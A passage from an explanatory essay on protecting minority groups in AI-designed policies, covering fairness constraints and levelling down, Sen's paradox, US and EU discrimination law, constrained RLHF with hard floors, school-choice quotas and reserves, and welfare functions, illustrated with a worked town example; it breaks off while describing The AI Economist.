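This can happen without the developer intending it. Requiring equal recall does not set how high recall must be, and even a system that flags nobody meets the requirement. Developers therefore look for the most accurate system among those with roughly equal recall across groups. Changing the predictions about which the system is least confident reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases. Raising the worse-served group to the level of the better-served one would mean overriding more confident predictions, so the search tends to move both groups towards the middle. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017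 proof that, for a system with well-calibrated confidence scores, this is the optimal way to satisfy the constraint.

They also ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits. With Fairlearn, they used standard census data and enforced three kinds of parity in turn. With IBM's AI Fairness 360, they used German credit data and reweighted the training examples. In every case the worse-off group improved and the better-off group got worse. These tests do not show how much of the loss was levelling down, the avoidable part that helps nobody. Some of it may be redistribution, since a bank that can make only a fixed number of loans has to give fewer to one group in order to give more to another. Stronger evidence comes from a computer vision study that Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss, in which most fairness methods reduced average recall for every group.

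Hu and Chen prove a related result about making a parity constraint stricter. They study a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a straight boundary between the people who get a "yes" and those who get a "no". The constraint is

|covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary| ≤ ε

where distance is positive on the "yes" side and negative on the other, and a smaller ε means a stricter standard. As ε falls, the boundary moves. For small changes nobody crosses it, so the system scores as fairer while every applicant gets the same decision as before. At certain values of ε, somebody does cross, and it can be a person who loses a "yes". If one group's approval rate falls from 60% to 50% and the other's from 40% to 35%, the gap has narrowed from 20 points to 15 and both groups are worse off.

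Hu and Chen prove that a designer who always prefers the stricter constraint (the smaller ε) will sometimes choose a result that is worse for both groups and makes the classifier less accurate. On the same census data, the welfare of men and of women rose and fell several times as they tightened the constraint, and some stricter settings gave both fewer approvals than looser ones. The result doesn't establish how often this happens or how severe the losses are. The constraint is also a convenient proxy for the gap in approval rates, and welfare here is measured by approvals, including mistaken ones.

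Designers can avoid the problem without giving up on the worse-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a set level of a measure such as recall. This floor gives designers no reason to make anyone worse off just to narrow a gap. Beretta and colleagues list a definition called "preferred impact", which uses equality only as a benchmark and requires each group to do at least as well as it would under parity. With E as the benchmark, B, C and D pass and A fails.

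Some people will still want equality for its own sake. Large gaps can give the richer group power over the poorer one, and Hu and Chen accept that some reasons to limit inequality are left out of a count of benefits. A designer with that view should state the reason, say how much loss the smaller gap justifies, and report each group's results separately, because a single figure for the gap doesn't show whether anyone gained.

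### Rights that conflict with unanimous preference

An enforceable right seems the most secure protection, since no majority can vote it away. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with the complaint that majority decisions are illiberal: if you want pink walls in your own house, it shouldn't matter that most people would like them white. He then proved that even a very small set of such rights can clash with unanimity. No procedure for choosing among policies can meet all three of these conditions:

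- It works for every possible combination of individual preferences.
- If everyone prefers x to y, society prefers x to y.
- At least two people each have a pair of options over which their own preference decides.

Sen's example involves a prude, a less prudish man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either man could read it, or neither.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The other man reads it |
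| Other man | The prude reads it | The other man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather read the book himself than let the other man enjoy it, and the other man would also rather the prude read it, because he thinks it would do the prude good. If each person may decide whether he himself reads, nobody reading beats the prude reading, because the prude doesn't want to read. The other man reading beats nobody reading, because the other man does want to. But both men prefer the prude reading to the other man reading. Every option loses to another, so no choice respects both men's rights and their unanimous preference.

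Groups can run into the same difficulty. Suppose each of two groups has the right to decide whether to hold a noisy festival, which gives each of its own members a benefit of 1 and each member of the other group a loss of 3. Each group gains by holding one, whatever the other does, so both do and everyone ends up at −2, though all the residents would prefer no festivals. An AI system that treats both rights as hard constraints could recommend a policy that the whole town would vote against.

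Saari and Petron (2019) reply that Sen's cycle shows people making each other worse off, so the theorem is less about the right to choose than it appears. One of their solutions is to let a person decide alone only when the choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others, meaning it does not leave people who have no say in it much worse off. Both choices in Sen's example impose such externalities, because each man's decision replaces the other man's favourite outcome with the one he likes least.

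This reply resolves the paradox, but someone must then decide which harms count. The reply works better for the festivals, whose noise keeps people awake, than for the prude, who suffers only from knowing what another man is reading. If disapproval alone can cancel a right, a minority loses the right to any practice the majority finds offensive enough, and protecting such practices is a large part of why minorities want rights.

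Sen's theorem is less of a threat to a floor on payments. If every resident prefers whichever policy pays them more, any policy that everyone prefers to an acceptable one also pays the protected group more, so it meets the floor too. The theorem also requires at least two people with rights, so it does not apply when only one group has a veto. The danger grows as designers give more groups rights over matters that affect their neighbours.

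### Naming a group under United States law

When a public authority adopts an AI-designed policy, the law may already rule out some definitions of the protected group. In the United States, the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution almost never lets government treat people differently by race. Courts apply strict scrutiny, which means the government must show a compelling interest and use race no more than that interest requires. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended race-conscious university admissions as practised at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In that decision, the Supreme Court said its precedents had identified only two compelling interests outside university admissions: preventing imminent and serious danger in prisons, and remedying specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination. Neither covers a general wish to help a disadvantaged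 race.

The US Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) concerns something close to a hybrid objective. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act protects racial minorities from electoral maps that give them less opportunity than other voters to elect the candidates they prefer. In 2022, a federal judge held that Louisiana's map probably violated Section 2 because it lacked an additional majority-Black district. The state drew a new map with one, and other voters sued. On April 29, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander.

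The Court added compliance with Section 2 to the short list of compelling interests, but it read the section narrowly. A state now violates Section 2 only when the evidence strongly suggests that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. The majority also redefined the baseline for what minority voters can claim. It is now the opportunity that a randomly selected voter would have under the state's permissible criteria for drawing districts, which may include helping one party.

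Challengers must now produce an alternative map that meets all the state's legitimate goals, including its political ones, without using race as a criterion. The Court reasoned that computers make such a map easy to find if one exists. Challengers must also show that racial voting patterns are not simply party loyalty, which is difficult in states where race and party are correlated. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* describes the result as significantly narrowing these claims. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan called Section 2 "all but dead-letter" because motive is so hard to prove, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case*.

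A racial floor in an AI system's objective would resemble the district map at issue in *Callais*, which Louisiana drew to include a district with a Black majority, so it would probably face strict scrutiny, and few justifications would survive. Courts are much more lenient about policies that distinguish people by income, so a floor for the poorest residents is legally safer. But it protects members of a racial minority only if they are poor, and a court could still object if it found that the real aim was racial.

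Under the separate doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful because it hurts one group more than another without adequate justification. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognized it in housing law in 2015. Federal enforcement has since weakened. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for bodies that receive federal money. Neither step repealed the statutes. *Callais* adds a constitutional objection in voting law. Because the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination, in the Court's view Congress cannot use its power to enforce that amendment to ban voting rules solely for their unequal effects.

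### Naming a group under European Union law

EU law is more concerned with effects. The Race Equality Directive (2000) covers employment, education, social protection and access to goods and services. It prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The directive allows such a rule only if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. A policy such as A could therefore be unlawful if the town's minority were an ethnic group, even if nobody intended the harm.

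The directive also allows but doesn't require member states to take positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. The EU's Court of Justice has limited positive action in cases about women's employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because a male candidate could still be chosen for reasons specific to him. By analogy, a floor that allows for individual circumstances looks legally safer than an automatic preference, though neither case was about a floor.

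Designers also need data on who belongs to the group, but EU data protection law generally forbids processing information about ethnicity, health or religion without a specific exception. The AI Act (2024) provides one for detecting and correcting bias, with strict safeguards, but this does not allow designers to use ethnicity to calculate people's payments.

Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, public bodies will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most such systems. Each assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms those groups risk, and what the body will do if the harms occur. The list of high-risk uses generally includes AI systems that evaluate who qualifies for essential public benefits, but it may not include a system that only helps to draft a tax schedule.

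## Hard constraints

Once designers have chosen a group, a measure and a floor, they can make the floor a hard constraint, so that residents vote only on policies that meet it. In the town, the winner depends on how high the floor is.

| Floor for each minority resident | Policies that qualify | Winner | Majority gets | Minority gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | B, C, D | B | 8 | 5 |
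| 6 | C, D | C | 7 | 6 |
| 7 to 9 | D | D | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | None | None | – | – |

The majority's loss rises in jumps as the floor rises. Each majority resident loses 1 when the floor goes from 5 to 6, and another 2 when it goes from 6 to 7. At a floor of 7, D is the only policy left, and it gives the minority 9, so raising the floor from 7 to 9 causes no further loss.

This rule is easy to apply by hand to four policies. It is harder to apply to a language model, which has a vast number of possible answers to each prompt and whose designers can only estimate each answer's value to each group. Latham and Moharrami worked out how to impose a floor in that setting.

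### The constrained problem

Their method starts from a fixed set of comparisons. For each prompt, the existing language model, called the reference policy, supplies two answers, and both populations label the pair. Training then has to solve this problem:

maximise E[r₁] − η × KL(π, π₀), subject to E[r₂] ≥ f

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The new policy, which gives each possible answer to each prompt a probability |
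| π₀ | The reference policy |
| r₁, r₂ | The reward of an answer to the target population and to the protected group |
| E[ ] | The average over prompts and over the answers that π gives |
| KL(π, π₀) | How far π has drifted from π₀: the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers π gives, which is zero when the two are identical |
| η | The price of drifting |
| f | The floor, on a scale that engineers have already calibrated |

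Each of the two rewards is a weighted sum of numbers that describe the prompt and the answer. Engineers fit each reward's weights as they would for a pooled reward model, but use only one group's choices, so the majority's labels don't affect r₂, however many there are.

The next step is to move the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ. The result is called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r₁ + λr₂] − η × KL(π, π₀) − λ × f

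For any fixed λ, the last term is a constant, so the best policy is the one that ordinary RLHF would produce for the combined reward r₁ + λr₂. That policy has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the probabilities must add up to 1, and at the optimum no small shift of probability from one answer to another can improve the total. This requires log(π(a)/π₀(a)) to equal (r₁(a) + λr₂(a))/η plus the same constant for every answer a, which gives

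π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp((r₁(a) + λr₂(a)) / η)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all answers turns it into probabilities. The formula adjusts the reference policy to make answers with a high combined reward more likely. A larger λ gives the protected group's reward more influence, and a larger η keeps the new policy closer to the reference policy.

The search over all possible policies has now become a search for one number. Raising λ by a small amount raises the group's average reward at a rate equal to the variance of r₂ under the current policy, divided by η. Variance is never negative, so a higher λ never hurts the group on average. The algorithm starts at λ = 0 and stops immediately if the group is already at or above the floor. Otherwise it repeats this update:

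new λ = λ − (E[r₂] − f) / S

While the group is below the floor, the bracketed term is negative and λ increases. S is a constant large enough to prevent overshooting, and the algorithm keeps λ between zero and a preset maximum R.

We can run the method on the town if a computer draws the policy at random each month. Let r₁ be the majority's payment and r₂ the minority's. We start from a lottery that gives each policy a 25% chance, and set η to 1 and the floor to 5. Latham and Moharrami set S using the range of r₂, which is 8 here, so S = 8²/4 = 16.

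| Updates so far | λ | Chance of A | Minority's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84% | 1.71 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 67% | 2.49 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 50% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 38% | 4.09 |
| Many | 0.59 | 24% | 5.00 |

The final multiplier, λ, is the rate at which the objective falls as the floor rises. Raising the floor by 0.1 would lower the objective by about 0.06. Designers choose only the floor, and the algorithm finds a λ large enough to meet it. The floor is therefore still a hard constraint, even though λ enters the formula like a penalty.

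### Averages and individual cases

The final lottery meets the floor exactly, but only on average. In almost one month out of four it picks A, which leaves every minority resident with 1. Latham and Moharrami add that even the average guarantee fails if people start asking a different mix of questions.

For a town choosing one lasting policy, the rule in the first table is safer because it excludes A altogether. Engineers could similarly block every chatbot answer whose estimated r₂ is too low. But this filter would need an accurate estimate for each answer, and the method can often bound the error in an average more tightly than the error in its worst single estimate.

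The guarantee also assumes that both true rewards are weighted sums of the chosen numbers. If they are not, collecting more comparisons may never remove the error. The reference policy must give every answer some chance, because the formula can only reweight answers that this policy could have produced. The algorithm must also calculate the averages exactly, which is easy with a short list of candidate answers but a strong assumption for a model that writes freely.

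### Allowing for estimation error

The algorithm works with an estimate of r₂, so it can satisfy the floor on paper and miss it in reality. Let ε₂ be the largest error in the estimate, at some stated level of confidence. After T updates, the true shortfall is at most

ε₂ + S × R / (T + 1)

More computing shrinks the second term. Only more or better data shrinks ε₂, and halving it takes roughly four times as many comparisons.

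Latham and Moharrami also give a conservative version, which raises the floor from f to f + ε₂. If the error bound holds and the estimated average clears the higher floor, the true average clears the original one. This version finds λ by bisection. It starts with one value of λ that is too low and another that is high enough, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the crossing point. After 20 rounds the interval is about a million times narrower. It returns the upper end of that interval, so any remaining inaccuracy favours the protected group.

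The extra margin can make the majority worse off. Suppose the town's estimates of minority payments might be wrong by 0.5, so B's estimated 5 could really be 4.5. To protect the minority against this possible error, the town raises the floor from 5 to 5.5. B no longer qualifies, so the town adopts C, which leaves each majority resident 1 worse off even if the estimate for B was correct.

With real data the margin can be too large to use. In the general formula, ε₂ depends on B, an assumed limit on the size of the rewards, and grows roughly as e^(2B) up to a ceiling of 2B. In Latham and Moharrami's experiment on real comparisons, B was about 116, based on the fitted weights, which gives an error bound of 232. The floor was only 0.24 above the reference policy's score, and raising it by 232 would have ruled out every policy. They ran the experiment with the ordinary floor.

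### Safety as the goal, helpfulness as the floor

That experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that records which of two answers to a prompt is safer and which is more helpful. Latham and Moharrami trained on about 74,000 comparisons and kept 7,000 for testing. They converted each prompt and answer into 768 numbers and fitted one reward for safety and another for helpfulness. The policy only chose between the two answers already in the dataset. The reference policy favoured whichever answer a small language model, Alpaca-7B, was more likely to write. The goal was to maximise the safety reward (r₁) while keeping the helpfulness reward (r₂) at or above a minimum.

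| | Reference policy, training data | Constrained policy, training data | Constrained policy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated safety | −1.8997 | −1.6034 | −1.6044 |
| Estimated helpfulness | −0.8867 | −0.6479 | −0.6287 |
| Estimated violation of the floor (−0.6473) | 0.2394 | 0.0006 | 0.0000 |

The estimated violation fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006 in training and disappeared on the test data. Safety also improved. The algorithm evidently worked as intended with the fitted rewards.

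The result is weak evidence about protecting people, because the labels describe two qualities of an answer and the experiment had no protected group. Latham and Moharrami also used the model's fitted rewards to set the floor, placing it 70% of the way from the reference policy's estimated helpfulness to the highest score that any choice between the two answers could reach. This guaranteed that some policy could meet the floor, and the starting violation of 0.2394 is 70% of the distance between those two scores. They then scored the finished policy with the same rewards, so the table would not reveal an error in them. The table also omits a policy trained without the floor, so it doesn't show how much the floor reduced safety.

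Their small simulation comes closer to testing the guarantee, because they generated the data and so knew the true rewards. It had 100 prompts with ten possible answers each and up to 3,000 comparisons. As the number of comparisons grew, both the true violation and the loss in the target population's reward moved towards zero. The initial violation was larger when the reference policy leaned towards the target population's preferences, which is probably usual when a majority has supplied most of the earlier training data.

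### Floors that no policy can meet

If the floor is 10, the town has no policies to vote on. Latham and Moharrami require Slater's condition, which means at least one policy must give the protected group strictly more than the floor. Engineers can check this easily when they have a list of candidate answers. For each prompt, they pick the answer with the highest estimated r₂, then average those estimates. If the average is below the floor, no policy can reach it.

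The λ needed to meet a floor rises as the floor approaches this limit. In the town lottery, λ is 0.59 for a floor of 5, 1.19 for a floor of 8 and 1.93 for a floor of 8.9. A floor of exactly 9 would require the lottery to pick D every time, which no finite λ can achieve because the formula always gives the other policies some chance.

If engineers skipped the check and ran the basic algorithm with a floor of 10, λ would rise to its maximum and stay there. The output would be a lottery that picks D almost every time and still breaks the constraint. The conservative version stops and reports that it could not certify a feasible policy. This does not prove that the floor is impossible to meet, since the margin for error may have caused the failure. With a possible error of 0.5, a floor of 8.7 becomes 9.2, so the algorithm stops even though D's true value is 9.

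It can also be impossible to meet two floors together even when each is achievable separately. Suppose the town promises every resident at least 7. Policies A, B and C give the majority at least 7, and D gives the minority at least 7, but no single policy does both. Choosing among them by lottery does not help, because any lottery that gives the minority an average of 7 gives the majority at most 6.5. The method extends to several groups, each with its own λ, but only if one policy meets all the floors at once.

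If a check fails, the town can lower a floor or look for policies that are not on the list. For instance, a policy that paid each majority resident 4 and each minority resident 10 would make a floor of 10 feasible. The computer can report the conflict, but it has no basis for deciding which floor to lower.

### Building a constraint into the structure

Designers can also build a system that cannot produce certain policies. Koster and colleagues did this in a limited way with the network that shared out coins in their investment game. The network represents each player as a node in a graph. For every pair of players, it computes a message from their endowments and contributions. It adds up the messages arriving at each node and combines the sum with that player's own data. After another round of messages, it gives each player a score, and a last step turns the four scores into shares of the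 fund.

Every node uses the same formulas, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so if players 2 and 3 swap endowments and contributions, they also swap shares. Koster and colleagues point out that this rules out policies such as "never distribute anything to Player 2". The network also has no memory, so it cannot penalise players for their earlier behaviour. Unlike a floor estimated from data, this equal treatment applies in every round and for every input, even if a biased rule would win more votes.

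But the symmetry protects positions, not groups. The network's inputs show who has 10 coins and who has 2, so a rule that gives less to anyone with 10 coins is still symmetrical. The mechanism trained on simulated rational players had the same structure, yet it neglected the head player. Likewise, a system that sets payments can apply the same formula to every resident and still produce policy A if it takes neighbourhood as an input and most minority residents live in one neighbourhood.

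A structural floor would have to limit what people receive. In the investment game, designers could guarantee each of the four players a tenth of the fund by setting

share = 0.1 + 0.6 × (the network's share)

The shares would still add up to one. Koster and colleagues did not test this guarantee, and it could weaken the mechanism they found. Players liked a rule that returned almost nothing to free riders, but this one would pay a tenth of the fund to someone who contributed nothing. If people then contributed less, the fund would shrink, and the guaranteed payment would shrink with it.

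### School quotas that hurt minority students

A constraint can also harm the group it protects, and the best-understood examples come from school admissions. Many school districts use an algorithm called deferred acceptance. Students rank schools by preference, and each school ranks students by priority, such as how close they live. Every student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone with lower priority, and this repeats until there are no more rejections. The outcome is stable, which means that no student misses out on a school they prefer to their own if it has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority.

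Some districts added a majority quota, a hard limit on how many majority students a school may admit, to leave more room for minority students. Kojima (2012), in *School choice*, proved that in some situations affirmative action makes every minority student worse off, whichever stable mechanism the district uses. He found the same problem with top trading cycles, an alternative algorithm that lets students trade their priorities.

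An example with three students and two schools shows how a quota does this. Northside has two seats and Southside has one. Ana and Ben belong to the majority and prefer Northside. Cara belongs to the minority and prefers Southside. Both schools rank Ana first, Ben second and Cara third.

| Rule at Northside | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | Northside (1st choice) | Northside (1st choice) | Southside (1st choice) |
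| At most one majority student | Northside (1st choice) | Southside (2nd choice) | Northside (2nd choice) |

The quota forces Northside to reject Ben. He then applies to Southside, where he has priority over Cara, so she ends up at Northside, which she did not want. The quota leaves both of them worse off and no one better off.

Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013), in *Effective affirmative action in school choice*, ran simulations in which quotas made up to 25% of minority students and 55% of majority students worse off in some settings. These are the worst results, not averages, but they arise from ordinary uncertainty about how many minority students will want a given school. Even quotas set at the expected number of majority students led to losses when demand varied slightly. Schools cannot easily relax quotas when seats stay empty, because courts and school boards often set them.

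Kojima's result suggests that his condition of minimal responsiveness, which Pápai (2023) explains in *UTMD Lecture 1*, is a useful test for any group protection. It requires that if a stronger policy changes anything for minority students, at least one of them is better off. Majority quotas can fail even this weak requirement.

Raising a floor on the group's own welfare never makes the group worse off, provided that the computer finds the best policy and measures welfare correctly. If the winner changes, the old winner must have left the group below the new floor and the new winner must put it at or above that floor, so the group gains. Tightening a cap on the majority, however, can hurt the group. Suppose the town adds E, the policy that gives everyone 4, and limits what majority residents may receive. With a cap of 5, D and E qualify, D wins, and each minority resident gets 9. With a cap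 of 4, only E qualifies, and each minority resident gets 4.

Measuring correctly includes predicting how people will react. The quota at Northside looks helpful until Ben responds by applying somewhere else. A floor for the tail players in the investment game could fail in the same way if designers calculated it assuming the head player would keep contributing.

### Reserved seats

Hafalir and colleagues proposed replacing quotas with minority reserves. A school with a reserve of ten gives minority applicants priority over majority applicants until it has admitted ten of them. If fewer apply, majority students can take the remaining reserved seats. In the example, Northside would reserve one seat, no minority student would apply for it, and Ana, Ben and Cara would all get their first choices.

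Each quota's matching reserve is the school's capacity minus the quota. For every stable assignment under quotas, there is a stable assignment under the matching reserves that every student likes at least as much. In simulations, moving from quotas to reserves helped up to 30% of minority students and up to 50% of majority students.

Reserves can also hurt minority students. Hafalir and colleagues proved only that at least one minority student does no worse than without affirmative action, and they give an example in which nobody benefits. Three schools have one seat each. Majority student M has the highest priority at every school, followed by minority students A and B. Without a reserve, A gets her first choice. When another school reserves its seat for minority students, B applies there and displaces M, who then takes A's seat. A applies to the reserved school, where she has priority over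 B. A ends up at her second choice, and B goes to the same school as before.

Such cases were uncommon in the simulations. Compared with no affirmative action, about 50 times as many minority students gained from reserves as lost. Districts can also ensure that no minority student does worse than without the policy if every school reserves at least as many seats as minority students would have filled there without it. Hafalir and colleagues recommend estimating those numbers from past years, because students might be able to manipulate a system that first ran the current year's admissions without reserves.

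Other research on the benefits of reserves is more mixed. Liu (2021), in *On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice*, showed that quotas and reserves produce the same assignment when the market is "effectively competitive" or contains enough schools, so replacing quotas with reserves matters most in small systems. Escobar and Huerta (2024), in *Segregation and affirmative action in school choice*, combined theory with simulations on admissions data and found that reserves reduced segregation and gave more students their first choice, but also left more students in unattractive schools. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Affirmative action through minority reserves*, adding reserves made assignments more stable, but the efficiency gains were disappointing. The theory assumes that participants report their preferences truthfully, but real participants do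 not always do so.

### Hard and soft bounds

A majority quota limits how many students from one group a school may admit, but it does not ensure that the school admits anyone from another group. If a school with 100 seats may admit at most 50 white students, it can comply by admitting 50 white students and nobody else. Ehlers, Hafalir and colleagues (2011) use this example in *School Choice with Controlled Choice Constraints* to argue that districts need minimum quotas as well as maximum ones.

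If floors and ceilings are both hard bounds, they may be impossible to meet, as when three schools must each admit ten minority students and the district has only 25. Even when the bounds can be met, *School choice with controlled choice constraints* (Ehlers, Hafalir and colleagues, 2014) shows that there may be no assignment that both avoids wasted seats and is fair, meaning that no student has a justified claim to another's place. Districts can guarantee only weaker versions of both properties, with fairness limited to students of the same type. The working paper adds that no procedure can meet the hard bounds and this limited form of fairness while always making it safe for students to report their true preferences.

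An alternative to hard constraints is to treat the floors and ceilings as soft bounds that set priorities. Each school gives first priority to students from groups below their floor, then to students from groups between their floor and ceiling, and last to students from groups above their ceiling. A school can still miss a floor or exceed a ceiling if the students with higher priority do not want the seats. Under these rules, a fair assignment without wasted seats always exists, and students cannot gain by misreporting their preferences.

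Soft bounds don't guarantee a minimum, since a school can finish the year below its floor. Ehlers and colleagues consider this acceptable because it happens only when students prefer to go elsewhere. This is a good reason to use reserves for places, jobs and other opportunities that people can decline, but it doesn't apply to payments in the town. A minority resident who receives 1 under policy A has not turned down a better offer, so a floor that can be broken whenever the majority wants something else would not protect them.

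## Penalties, weights and priority for the worst-off

A soft constraint penalizes harm to the minority, so the protection it gives depends on how large a penalty the designer sets. A large enough penalty can produce the same result as a hard floor. If the penalty is too small, the majority's gain from breaking the floor outweighs it.

In the town, the majority decides every vote and prefers whichever policy pays it more. The calculations below can therefore use M, the payment to each majority resident, in place of votes. The payment to each minority resident is m.

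### A fixed weight on the minority's payment

The simplest soft rule chooses the policy with the highest value of M + λm.

| Policy | Score | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + λ | 10.25 | 10.6 | 11 |
| B | 8 + 5λ | 9.25 | 11 | 13 |
| C | 7 + 6λ | 8.5 | 10.6 | 13 |
| D | 5 + 9λ | 7.25 | 10.4 | 14 |

A wins when λ is below 0.5, B wins between 0.5 and 0.75, and D wins above 0.75. Since the majority is four times as large as the minority, a λ of 0.25 counts every resident equally. A minority resident must count more than twice as much as a majority resident before B wins, and more than three times as much before D wins.

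C never wins. To see why, compare what each step towards the minority costs.

| Change | Each majority resident loses | Each minority resident gains | Loss per unit gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C to D | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

A step raises the score only if λ is larger than the figure in the last column. Any λ large enough to justify moving from B to C also justifies going on to D, so the computer never chooses C. This happens because C lies just inside the straight line from B to D on a graph of the two payments, and a fixed weight can select only points on the outer edge.

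A floor of 6 does reach C, because it rules out B. In general, a floor can reach any policy that cannot be improved for one group without making the other worse off. With a fixed weight, raising λ from 0.74 to 0.76 moves the town straight from B to D, which leaves each majority resident worse off by 3. No value of λ in between gives a compromise.

Lotteries change this. If the town draws its policy at random each month, with a 75% chance of B and a 25% chance of D, the minority averages 6 and the majority averages 7.25. The minority does as well as under C and the majority does slightly better, so C is no longer worth choosing. A weight of 0.75 now allows this compromise, but B, D and every mixture of the two score 11.75, so the designer still needs a floor of 6 to pick the right mixture. Latham and Moharrami's method for language models avoids such ties because its penalty for drifting from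 the reference policy leaves exactly one best lottery for each λ.

As with the lotteries that met the hard floor, the minority's 6 is only an average, and minority residents get 5 in three months out of four.

### A penalty for falling short

A fixed weight keeps rewarding payments to the minority however well off the minority becomes. A shortfall penalty stops at the floor. With a floor of 6, the score is

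M − λ × max(0, 6 − m)

| Policy | Shortfall | Score | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 − 5λ | 8.75 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| B | 1 | 8 − λ | 7.75 | 7.25 | 6.5 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A wins when λ is below 0.5, B wins between 0.5 and 1, and C wins above 1. When λ is 0.75, the town adopts B even though B breaks the floor, because each majority resident gains 1 from the breach and the penalty is only 0.75. Once λ is above 1, the penalty gives the same result as a hard floor. Raising λ further never leads to D, because payments above 6 earn no extra credit.

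A designer might square the shortfall to punish large breaches more severely. A would then lose 25λ and B only λ, so A stops being the best policy once λ passes 0.083, but B still beats C until λ reaches 1. If policies can vary continuously, a squared penalty may never fully enforce the floor. Suppose the majority gains 1 for every unit by which the minority falls short. A shortfall of s then adds s − λs² to the policy's score, which is highest at s = 1/(2λ). Even with λ at 10, the highest-scoring policy leaves the minority 0.05 short. An unsquared penalty with any λ above 1 would remove the shortfall.

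Soft penalties also give an answer when no policy can meet the floor. With a floor of 10, every policy falls short, so the penalty ranks them exactly as a fixed weight would and chooses D when λ is above 0.75. This is more useful than an empty list, but the designer should report the shortfall so that residents don't think the system guarantees them 10.

### Welfare functions

Weights and shortfall penalties name the protected group in advance. A welfare function applies one formula to everybody and gives more weight to whoever has less. A widely studied family is α-fairness, which Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, trace to the economist Anthony Atkinson's work of 1970:

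W = Σ u^(1 − α) / (1 − α) when α ≠ 1

W = Σ log u when α = 1

Here u is one person's welfare, the sum covers everyone, and α measures aversion to inequality. A small gain in that person's welfare adds u^(−α) per unit to the total. If one person has 5 and another has 10, a small gain for the worse-off person counts the same as an equal gain for the other when α is 0, twice as much when α is 1, and four times as much when α is 2.

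When α is 0, the formula is utilitarian and adds up everyone's welfare. When α is 1, it ranks policies by the product of everyone's welfare, as the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. Under this rule, a small change is an improvement if the percentage gains add up to more than the percentage losses. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches maximin, which considers only the welfare of the worst-off person.

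| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all residents (α = 0) | 8.2 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 | A |
| Nash product over all residents (α = 1), as a geometric mean | 6.31 | 7.28 | 6.79 | 5.62 | B |
| Maximin | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | C |
| Mean of the two groups' averages | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7 | D |

As α rises from zero, the town's choice changes from A to B at about 0.56 and from B to C at about 4.4. C can win here because a group's weight falls as its payment rises. Moving from C to D raises the minority's payment from 6 to 9, where extra payments count for less, and lowers the majority's from 7 to 5, where losses count for more.

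D does not win at any α if each resident counts once. It wins in the last row because each group counts once, so a minority resident counts four times as much as a majority resident. D would also win under the Nash product if each group counted as one person, since its product is 5 × 9 = 45 and C's is 42. Designers therefore have to say whether they are counting people or groups, which can matter as much as the choice of α. Maximin gives the same result either way in the town, because it ignores how many people are in each position.

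Most of these rules also need a scale with a meaningful zero. When α is 1 or more, a policy that leaves anyone with nothing scores minus infinity, so it loses to any policy that leaves everyone with something. That is sensible for income, but reward scores from RLHF can be negative and have an arbitrary zero, so designers cannot use them in the Nash product without calibrating them.

### Equality times productivity

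*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) shows how a welfare function can work in AI policy design. The researchers trained a neural network, called the planner, to set taxes in a simulated economy of four or ten agents. The agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. Each house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the agents.

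The agents learn at the same time as the planner, and they may work less when taxes rise. This makes training unstable, because each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Zheng and colleagues first trained the agents without taxes, then phased taxes in gradually, starting with highly random rates so that the agents learned to respond to many schedules before the planner settled on one.

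In one version, the planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and ranges from 0 when one agent has everything to 1 when all have the same. For N agents, multiplying the two gives

total coins − (sum of the gaps between every pair of agents) / (N − 1)

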